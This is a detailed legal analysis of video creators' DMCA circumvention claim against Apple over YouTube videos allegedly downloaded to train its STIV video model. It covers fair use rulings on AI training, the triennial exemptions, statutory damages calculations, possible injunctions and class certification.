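The creators say that a circumvention claim needs no registration, and the wording of the law supports them. The registration requirement in section 411(a) applies to a civil action "for infringement". Section 1201(a) protects any work that copyright protects, registered or not, and section 1203 lets anyone injured by a violation sue. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire*, which Apple cites on borrowed passwords, the New York court observed that failing to register a work does not bar a DMCA claim. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled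 on the point, and Apple did not raise it among the three grounds of its motion.

### Fair use and AI training

Courts decide whether copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. The main AI rulings have depended largely on purpose and market effect. Copying for a new purpose, which courts call "transformative", is more likely to be fair use.

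Two judges in Seeborg's district ruled on generative AI within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup held that training language models on books was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's training highly transformative and said that the thirteen authors suing therefore had to win decisively on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). They lost because they had no evidence of that harm.

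Chhabria added that training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. A plaintiff with better evidence might therefore have beaten the same defense.

In the first appellate ruling, on 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected the fair use defense of Ross Intelligence. Ross had trained a legal search engine on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the case did not involve generative AI. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), Ross's tool returned quotations from court opinions, which nobody can copyright. It did not reproduce the headnotes for its users.

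Commentators disagree about how far the Third Circuit's decision in Thomson Reuters v. Ross reaches. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports the court's description of the dispute, which suggests that the court saw little need for special rules about AI. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) takes the rightsholders' side. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says that the court did fair use a disservice and misapplied copyright's merger doctrine to the headnotes. That doctrine denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Ross built a direct competitor to the product it copied, so a company whose model does something different can argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it. The decision also doesn't bind courts in California.

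More rulings are expected. In New York, Judge Stein has pending motions for summary judgment in the combined suits against OpenAI. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, calls this the most important opportunity yet to resolve the question. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, argues in a brief opposing OpenAI that training is not transformative and that it harms a real market for training licenses. In San Francisco, Judge Charles Breyer scheduled a hearing for 30 October in a similar case about Mosaic's language models. As of 5 December 2026, no federal appeals court is known to have ruled on generative AI training.

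An infringement suit against Apple would therefore have been risky, and market harm would have been the hardest part. Apple's researchers described STIV in a paper, and no known Apple product uses it, so the creators could hardly have shown that they lost viewers because of it. Courts also consider what would happen if everyone did the same, which would have helped the creators somewhat. They could have claimed lost license fees, but Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licenses as market harm. Ted Entertainment also claims lost license fees in the circumvention complaint against Apple, but as an injury rather than as an answer to a fair use defense.

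How a company obtained its copies may also affect fair use, but the law is unsettled. Alsup doubted that copying from pirate sites could ever be fair, though he did not need to decide the question. Chhabria treated Meta's downloading as part of its transformative purpose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, take a similar view in the Mosaic case. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), they warn that a rule about the source of training data would threaten uses that benefit the public.

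The Copyright Office said in its May 2025 report on AI training that knowingly using pirated or illegally accessed works should count against fair use but not decide the question by itself. If the creators prove circumvention, other plaintiffs could use the Office's reasoning in infringement suits over YouTube videos.

### Whether fair use can excuse circumvention

Section 1201(c)(1) provides that nothing in the section affects "defenses to copyright infringement, including fair use". This preserves fair use as a defense to infringement claims, and the creators are not suing for infringement. It does not let anyone break an access control for a fair purpose, although it may seem to at first.

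The leading decision is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeal from the *Reimerdes* ruling on DVD encryption. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. He argued that section 1201(c)(1) allows people to circumvent encryption when they intend to make fair use of a film. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that the statute applies to the circumvention of digital protections and not to what people do with the material afterward.

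Corley also argued that the Constitution required an exception for fair use. The court answered that fair use has never guaranteed anyone a copy in the best available format. A critic could still quote a film's script or record the screen with a camera while the disc played.

*Corley* concerned the ban on dealing in tools, and it doesn't bind Seeborg. But Apple relies on it in its July motion to argue that the creators can't get remedies for what Apple did with the videos after any circumvention. If that use is irrelevant, Apple would have trouble arguing later in the case that training was a fair purpose that excused how it got the files.

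The Ninth Circuit has not decided whether fair use might be a defense to a section 1201 violation. Judge Callahan wrote in a footnote in *MDY* that the court was leaving the question open because MDY had not claimed that its use was fair. The rest of her opinion makes the defense harder to justify, because if someone can violate section 1201(a) without infringing a copyright, it is hard to see why a defense to infringement should excuse the violation. Still, Apple could use the footnote to argue for the defense on appeal. If the Ninth Circuit accepted the defense, the creators would face the dispute about AI training that their claim was meant to avoid.

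In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington also rejected a constitutional challenge to the ban as a whole. EFF represented Matthew Green, a computer security researcher, and Andrew Huang, an engineer, who argued that the ban violates the First Amendment because it prevents fair uses.

### The three-yearly exemptions

Congress expected the ban to catch some lawful uses, so it provided for exemptions. The permanent ones cover activities such as security testing and encryption research. The Librarian of Congress also grants temporary exemptions every three years, and the current set took effect in October 2024 and lasts until October 2027.

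Four of them come closest to the uses people make of YouTube videos:

| Purpose | Who may rely on it | Does it cover saving a YouTube stream? |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism or comment | Documentary filmmakers, makers of noncommercial videos and some others | Probably, but only short portions |
| Teaching | Teachers and students at schools, colleges and universities | Probably, but only short portions |
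| Text and data mining | Researchers at nonprofit universities, and students and staff they direct | No |
| Preservation | Libraries, archives and museums | No; it covers only damaged or deteriorating discs |

The Librarian of Congress first granted an exemption for text and data mining in 2021. Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in large collections, such as how often women speak in films of different decades. The exemption lets a university team break the encryption on films, but only on discs or downloads that the university owns or has licensed with no time limit. A YouTube video that the team can only stream doesn't qualify.

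The work must also be for scholarly research and teaching. The university must keep the collection secure, and the researchers may watch the films only to verify their findings. In 2024 the Librarian made it easier to share a collection with researchers at other universities, but left the main limits in place.

Apple would fail nearly all these conditions. Two of the sixteen STIV authors were at the University of California, Los Angeles, but that would not help, because the exemption does not cover streamed videos. According to Ted Entertainment, Apple has never asked for an exemption of its own. It would have had little chance of getting one, since applicants must show that their use is likely to be noninfringing, and the courts have not settled whether AI training infringes copyright.

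An exemption also covers only the act of circumvention. Nobody may sell or distribute tools for it, so a teacher who is allowed to break an access control may have to write the software herself.

### Critics, researchers and archivists

If YouTube's rolling cipher is an access control, the ban on circumventing it applies to everyone. A historian who saves a single public video with yt-dlp would violate section 1201(a), even if the copying itself is fair use, unless an exemption applies or the courts accept fair use as a defense to circumvention.

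EFF has made this objection for years, including about youtube-dl, the program from which yt-dlp descends. In October 2020 the RIAA asked GitHub to remove youtube-dl, and GitHub did. EFF wrote to GitHub on behalf of the program's developers, and GitHub restored it the next month. Defenders of youtube-dl pointed out that journalists used it to check footage, human rights groups to preserve evidence, and people with disabilities to change the playback speed.

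EFF also argued that youtube-dl does not circumvent anything. The program reads the instructions that YouTube sends to every browser, works out the signature and returns it. EFF compared this to a door that opens for anyone who reads aloud the password written on it. Two years later, Judge Underhill ruled against Yout over a similar service. The creators' recent victories make EFF's argument harder to win early in a case. The argument may still matter once courts have evidence about how the cipher works.

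Legal scholars objected to the statute soon after Congress passed it. In a 1999 article, Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that the specific exceptions were too narrow and that Congress should add a general one for other legitimate purposes. The Federal Circuit similarly worried in *Chamberlain* that a copyright owner could combine contract terms with a technical barrier and in effect repeal fair use for its own works. A video that the public may watch but not save is close to that situation.

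The first of the creators' two answers is that Congress saw the problem and chose its own remedy, a process for granting exemptions every three years. A House committee described that process in 1998 as a fail-safe for lawful uses. The Copyright Office later rejected a proposal to make exemptions easier to get when one measure controls both access and copying, as the creators say YouTube's does. According to a 2017 report that Ted Entertainment quotes, the Office reads section 1201(a)(1) as protecting access controls "even where prohibited conduct would not be infringing".

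This is a good answer to a judge, who has to apply the statute as Congress wrote it, but a less persuasive defense of the policy. The process is slow, applicants have to produce the evidence, and an archivist who learns that a channel will disappear next week cannot wait for the next round. The exemption for criticism also leaves out many of the Kleins' fellow creators, because a reaction video that earns advertising money is probably not noncommercial. In *Cordova*, one YouTube creator is already suing another over downloaded clips.

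The creators also respond that streaming depends on this protection. They write that if section 1201(a) covered only barriers that stop people from watching, copyright owners like them "would never make their works available" for on-demand streaming.

The creators' own history contradicts the argument that they would not post videos for free if people could lawfully save them. YouTube opened in 2005, and no court ruled on whether its measures were access controls until much later. Free programs for saving its videos were widely known for most of that time, yet Ted Entertainment uploaded more than 5,800 videos. A more convincing, weaker version of the argument is that some owners, particularly of films and music, would probably offer less for free if anyone could lawfully save a perfect copy, and that advertising pays for YouTube only if people keep returning to its player.

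Apple's alleged conduct differs greatly from an archivist's, but a court that adopts the creators' reading of "access" cannot limit it to large companies. Any protection for small, fair uses would have to come from the exemptions, a fair use defense or Congress. Screen recording is a partial solution, because a critic can play a video in YouTube's own player and record the screen without bypassing the cipher or the tokens. The picture may be worse, though, and YouTube's terms may still forbid the recording.

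### What a developer could do instead

A company that wants training videos can license them. Under section 1201(a), permission must come from the copyright owner, and a creator who has kept the original files can supply them without using YouTube's servers.

In January 2025, Bloomberg reported that AI companies were paying creators $1 to $4 a minute for unused footage. The clips in Panda-70M total about 10 million minutes, so at those rates they would cost $10 million to $40 million, which Apple could easily afford. If the plaintiffs' 508 videos yielded the average amount of footage, their clips would be worth only about $1,300 to $5,400.

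The prices are only a rough guide, because unused footage is a different product from a published video. Finding the owners could also cost more than paying them. Panda-70M draws on almost 3.8 million videos, many of which contain music, film clips or other material that the uploader doesn't own. In their Mosaic brief, EFF and Chamber of Progress cite the law professor Matthew Sag's article "The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale". Universities have interests on both sides. In a white paper for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo (2026) describe researchers there who want to train AI on scholarly content and publishers there who hope to profit from supplying it.

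YouTube itself has built part of a licensing system. On 16 December 2024, it announced a "third-party training" setting that lets creators permit outside companies to train AI models on their videos. The setting is off by default. Creators can allow every company or choose from a list, which at launch included Apple and every other defendant in the video creators' suits except Snap.

The setting records a creator's permission but provides no files or payment. When YouTube introduced it, the company said its terms would still forbid unauthorized scraping. A creator who turns it on for Apple has agreed to training, but not necessarily to the use of software that gets past the cipher. The Ninth Circuit made much the same distinction in *VidAngel* between permission to watch a film and permission to decrypt the disc.

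Still, a creator who chose Apple in YouTube's setting would fit poorly in a class that accuses Apple of taking videos without consent. Apple's researchers posted the STIV paper six days before YouTube announced the setting, so it came too late to affect the videos used for STIV.

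## Who can sue, what they could recover and the proposed class

Section 1203 lets "any person injured by a violation" of the ban on circumvention sue, even if that person did not build the measure that the defendant got past. This matters to the creators because they own the videos but had no part in designing or running YouTube's barriers.

Apple remarks in its *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed on 28 July, that the creators added no protection of their own. It bases no argument on this and does not list standing among the issues for the court. That was probably the right choice, because copyright owners have long sued over locks that other companies made. The film studios in *Reimerdes*, for example, relied on DVD encryption developed by Matsushita and Toshiba. The definition of circumvention also depends on whether the copyright owner authorized the act, which makes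 the owner an obvious plaintiff.

### The injuries the creators claim

In the April complaint, Ted Entertainment mainly claimed lost licensing fees and lost control, including the creators' power to decide which products their work is used to build. It also claimed the cost of finding and removing "infringing content". That claim seems to come from a different kind of case, since nobody accuses Apple of distributing the videos.

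In July the creators added allegations of losses similar to those they claim against ByteDance. According to Ted Entertainment's August brief, the scraping earned the creators no advertising revenue, Premium revenue or view counts, displaced the market for their works and deprived them of control over their files.

Apple has not yet disputed that the creators suffered an injury. It says their real objection is to "the unauthorized use of the works", which section 1201(a) does not cover. Law360 reported that the judge in the ByteDance case found similar claims of harm plausible. But Apple can challenge standing, which requires an injury, at any stage, because standing limits a federal court's power to hear a case.

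If Apple does, the creators will have to show more than a violation of the statute. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about false terrorist alerts in credit files, the Supreme Court required a concrete harm similar to one that courts have traditionally recognized. A lost fee easily meets that test, but loss of control is less certain to. The closest traditional harm may be trespass, for which a landowner can sue without losing any money, and Marybeth Peters compared circumvention to breaking and entering. That comparison is harder for the creators to use because Google owns the servers Apple allegedly entered.

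### What section 1203 pays

At any time before final judgment, a successful plaintiff can choose either actual damages plus any profits the defendant made from the violation, or statutory damages, which the court sets within a fixed range without proof of the amount lost.

The creators would almost certainly choose statutory damages. A license for all their listed clips would have cost a few thousand dollars at the prices AI companies reportedly paid for footage in early 2025. The creators would probably recover little from Apple's profits either, because no known Apple product uses STIV.

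Section 1203(c)(3)(A) sets statutory damages for violations of section 1201 at $200 to $2,500 "per act of circumvention". Some accounts give a much higher figure, including AI Law Wiki's *News Ted Entertainment Sues OpenAI Apple Amazon DMCA 2026* (2026), which reports that the creators want up to $150,000 per violation. That is the maximum for willful copyright infringement under section 504(c), a claim they have not brought. In the April complaint, the creators ask for the maximum the law allows without naming a figure.

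The creators allege that Apple acted willfully, but section 1203 has no higher damages range for willful violations. A judge could consider willfulness when choosing a figure between $200 and $2,500. Only repeat offenders face more, because the court can triple the damages if a defendant violates the section again within three years of a final judgment.

The table shows the range if each item in a row counts as one act, Apple obtained everything listed, and every owner could claim.

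| What the court counts | Number | At $200 each | At $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Fisher's listed videos | 8 | $1,600 | $20,000 |
| Golfholics' listed videos | 62 | $12,400 | $155,000 |
| Ted Entertainment's listed videos | 438 | $87,600 | $1,095,000 |
| All three plaintiffs' listed videos | 508 | $101,600 | $1.27 million |
| Panda-70M source videos, by the complaint's count | 3,098,462 | $620 million | $7.7 billion |
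| Panda-70M source videos, by Snap's count | 3,779,763 | $756 million | $9.4 billion |
| Panda-70M clips | 70,723,513 | $14.1 billion | $176.8 billion |

The amounts the three plaintiffs could recover for themselves are therefore trivial for Apple, and might not cover the cost of the lawsuit. Section 1203 lets the judge award attorneys' fees to the winning side, but does not require it. Nearly all the financial risk to Apple comes from the proposed class.

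### What counts as one act

The statute doesn't define an "act of circumvention", and the choice of unit changes the total more than the choice of dollar figure does.

Ted Entertainment argues that each clip involves a separate act of circumvention. Its April complaint says that extracting any clip means going back to the source video on YouTube. That is hard to believe of a large download, because a program can fetch a video once and cut it into 19 pieces on Apple's own machines, and cutting up a file doesn't circumvent anything.

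At the other extreme, Apple could argue that running one program under one plan was a single act, which would limit damages to $2,500 for everyone combined. That conflicts with the creators' account, in which the software has to solve the rolling cipher again for each video.

Counting by video seems the most natural choice, and the damages later awarded in the VidAngel case support it. In June 2019 a Los Angeles jury awarded the studios $1,250 for each of 819 titles whose protection VidAngel had circumvented, or about $1 million. It also awarded them $75,000 a title for infringement, or more than $61 million. At $1,250 a video, Ted Entertainment, Fisher and Golfholics would receive $635,000 between them.

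The answer could also depend on which measure the creators prove Apple circumvented. A program that changes its IP address after a block might download hundreds of videos belonging to dozens of people before YouTube blocks it again. If each change of address counts as one act of circumvention, there are far fewer acts than videos, and it is unclear which owner can claim for each act. The cipher is a better basis for damages as well as liability, because each solution is for a particular video, which has a particular owner.

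### Why the total could be far lower

Even if the court counts by video, damages could be lower than the $756 million to $9.4 billion calculated for Snap's full list. The class in the April complaint includes only people and entities in the United States, while Panda-70M includes YouTube videos regardless of their owners' country. Some uploaders had probably deleted listed videos or made them private before Apple tried to fetch them. Apple may also have downloaded only part of the list.

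As an illustration, if 40% of the source videos belong to US owners and Apple obtained half of those, about 756,000 videos would remain, worth $151 million to $1.9 billion. Nobody outside Apple knows what share it obtained, and a different guess would change the result by hundreds of millions of dollars.

A judge can also reduce or cancel the damages if Apple proves that it "was not aware and had no reason to believe" that it was breaking the law. Apple can point out that no appeals court had ruled on YouTube's measures in 2024. The creators can answer that a Connecticut judge had ruled against Yout in 2022, and that YouTube's chief executive publicly objected to such downloading in April 2024.

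The Constitution may also limit the total award. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a company had made about 1.85 million unlawful robocalls, and at the minimum of $500 a call, the award came to $925 million. The Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to consider whether the total was so disproportionate that it violated due process. An award of $200 for every video in Panda-70M would raise the same question.

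### Injunctions, files and the model

Section 1203(b)(1) lets a court issue injunctions "to prevent or restrain a violation". In the 1 July motion, Apple (2026) accepted that the statute allows an order against circumvention, but said it does not allow the order against infringement that the creators had requested. The creators then revised their request.

The creators now also want the court to impound and destroy the video files that Apple allegedly obtained. Apple objected in a footnote that the DMCA does not govern what happens to a work after circumvention. It cited *DISH Network v. Dimarco* (2012), in which a Nevada court impounded devices used to violate the ban on circumvention tools. The plaintiffs in that case accepted that some other products were not proper targets. Apple said it would raise the issue again if the creators' case survived, and the October ruling leaves it free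 to do so.

Ted Entertainment replied that Apple had confused what makes a defendant liable with what a court may order afterward. It is true that a judge who finds a violation can address its results even if those results are not part of the offense, but the case the creators cite, *Apple v. Psystar* (2011), is less convincing. There, the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction that Apple had won against a company selling computers that ran Apple's operating system. But Apple had proved infringement as well as circumvention, and copyright law separately allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies.

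Another part of section 1203 fits the request better, though the creators don't mention it in their argument. Under section 1203(b)(6), a court may order the destruction of "any device or product involved in the violation" as part of a final judgment. A download script that defeats the cipher easily fits that description. A video file is a harder fit because Apple obtained it through the violation rather than using it to commit the violation. The creators would have to persuade the court that "involved in" covers what a violation produces as well as the tools used to commit it.

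Losing the files might not hurt Apple much, since it has already trained the model. The creators allege in their April complaint that a model stores what it learns from the videos and cannot delete it. If that is true, destroying the files would not address their main grievance, and only retraining or deleting the model would. But the revised request, as Apple quotes it, covers "audiovisual files obtained" and not the model.

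A court probably could not order Apple to delete its STIV model under section 1203. The alleged violation was complete once the files reached Apple's machines, so the model was not involved in it, and deleting the model would not prevent another. Regulators have obtained such orders under other laws. In 2021, to settle a Federal Trade Commission case about deceiving consumers, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

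An injunction against future downloading would be more conventional, but the creators would have to show that Apple is likely to do it again, and the STIV paper is evidence only about Apple's past conduct.

### What the creators need for a class

Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, Seeborg can certify a class only if it is too large for every member to join the suit individually, the members' claims involve common questions, the named plaintiffs' claims are typical, and they and their lawyers will represent the others adequately. For a damages class, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be better than the alternatives.

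The proposed class should be large enough, since the creators estimate that it has thousands of members. They should also be able to show that individual suits are not a realistic alternative. Fisher could recover at most $20,000 for his eight videos if each counts once, which is too little to justify taking Apple to trial alone.

The creators also have strong common questions. If YouTube applied its measures uniformly, the question of whether they control access has the same answer for every video. Apple presumably used the same few programs for the whole list, so the same scripts and records would show whether it circumvented anything for all the creators' videos. Apple objected in July that some of the proposed common questions concern infringement, but one of those it cited is whether Apple downloaded the listed videos, which the creators must prove in any case.

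Ownership is the main obstacle. Ted Entertainment says the addresses in the dataset lead to each video's channel and so to its creator. But a channel name only shows who uploaded a video, and the uploader may not own it. A fan may have posted a television clip that belongs to a broadcaster, or a production company may have bought the rights to a video. Some uploaders choose a Creative Commons license that lets others reuse their work, and some footage, such as NASA's, has no US copyright.

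In 2023, James Donato, another judge in Seeborg's district, refused to certify a class of copyright owners in *Schneider v. YouTube*, largely because the court would have had to examine ownership and permission separately for each work. The creators can avoid such work-by-work questions about registration, but not the others.

The other individual question is whether Apple took a particular creator's video, and how hard that is to answer depends on Apple's records. If they list every file Apple fetched, a computer can compare them with Panda-70M in minutes. Without such records, each creator may struggle to prove it, and under *TransUnion* a class member whose video Apple never took can't recover damages. The Ninth Circuit held in *Olean v. Bumble Bee* (2022) that a class can include some uninjured people, provided that identifying them doesn't overwhelm the common questions.

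The April definition also needs rewording because it covers owners of videos that Apple extracted "through circumvention of YouTube's TPMs". Nobody could tell who belongs to the class until the court decided whether Apple broke the law. If Apple won, the class would have no members for the judgment to bind. Courts call this a *fail-safe* class, and the Ninth Circuit does not permit one. The creators could fix the definition by covering the US owners of listed videos that Apple downloaded.

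If Seeborg refuses to certify a class, the three plaintiffs can continue with their 508 videos. Everyone else would have to sue separately, within three years of when their claim arose. The proposed class action pauses that deadline for its members' individual claims, but not for a new class action, under *China Agritech v. Resh* (2018). A second class action over downloads made in 2024 could easily be filed too late.

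### The comparison with Anthropic's settlement

*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how much a certified class can change a case. The three authors who sued could have recovered only a small sum, by Anthropic's standards, for their own books. In July 2025 Judge Alsup certified a class of people who owned rights in books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries. Within weeks, Anthropic agreed to settle. Justin Nelson, one of the lawyers who led the authors' case, also appears on the creators' August brief against Apple.

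The $1.5 billion settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 titles, and Anthropic agreed to pay another $3,000 for each title beyond 500,000 on the final list. Anthropic also promised to destroy the pirated files, but not the models it had trained.

Alsup's class was manageable because its members had registered their copyrights, which gave the court a public record of who owned what but also kept the class small. Without a registration requirement, the creators' class could include far more works, but the creators have no comparable record to prove ownership.

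Each work would also bring less than in *Bartz*. The average payment there was $3,000 per work, which is four times the legal minimum for infringement ($750) and more than the maximum for an act of circumvention. Four times the minimum under section 1203 is $800. At that rate, the 756,000 videos in the earlier example would bring about $605 million, and the three plaintiffs' videos alone would bring $406,400.
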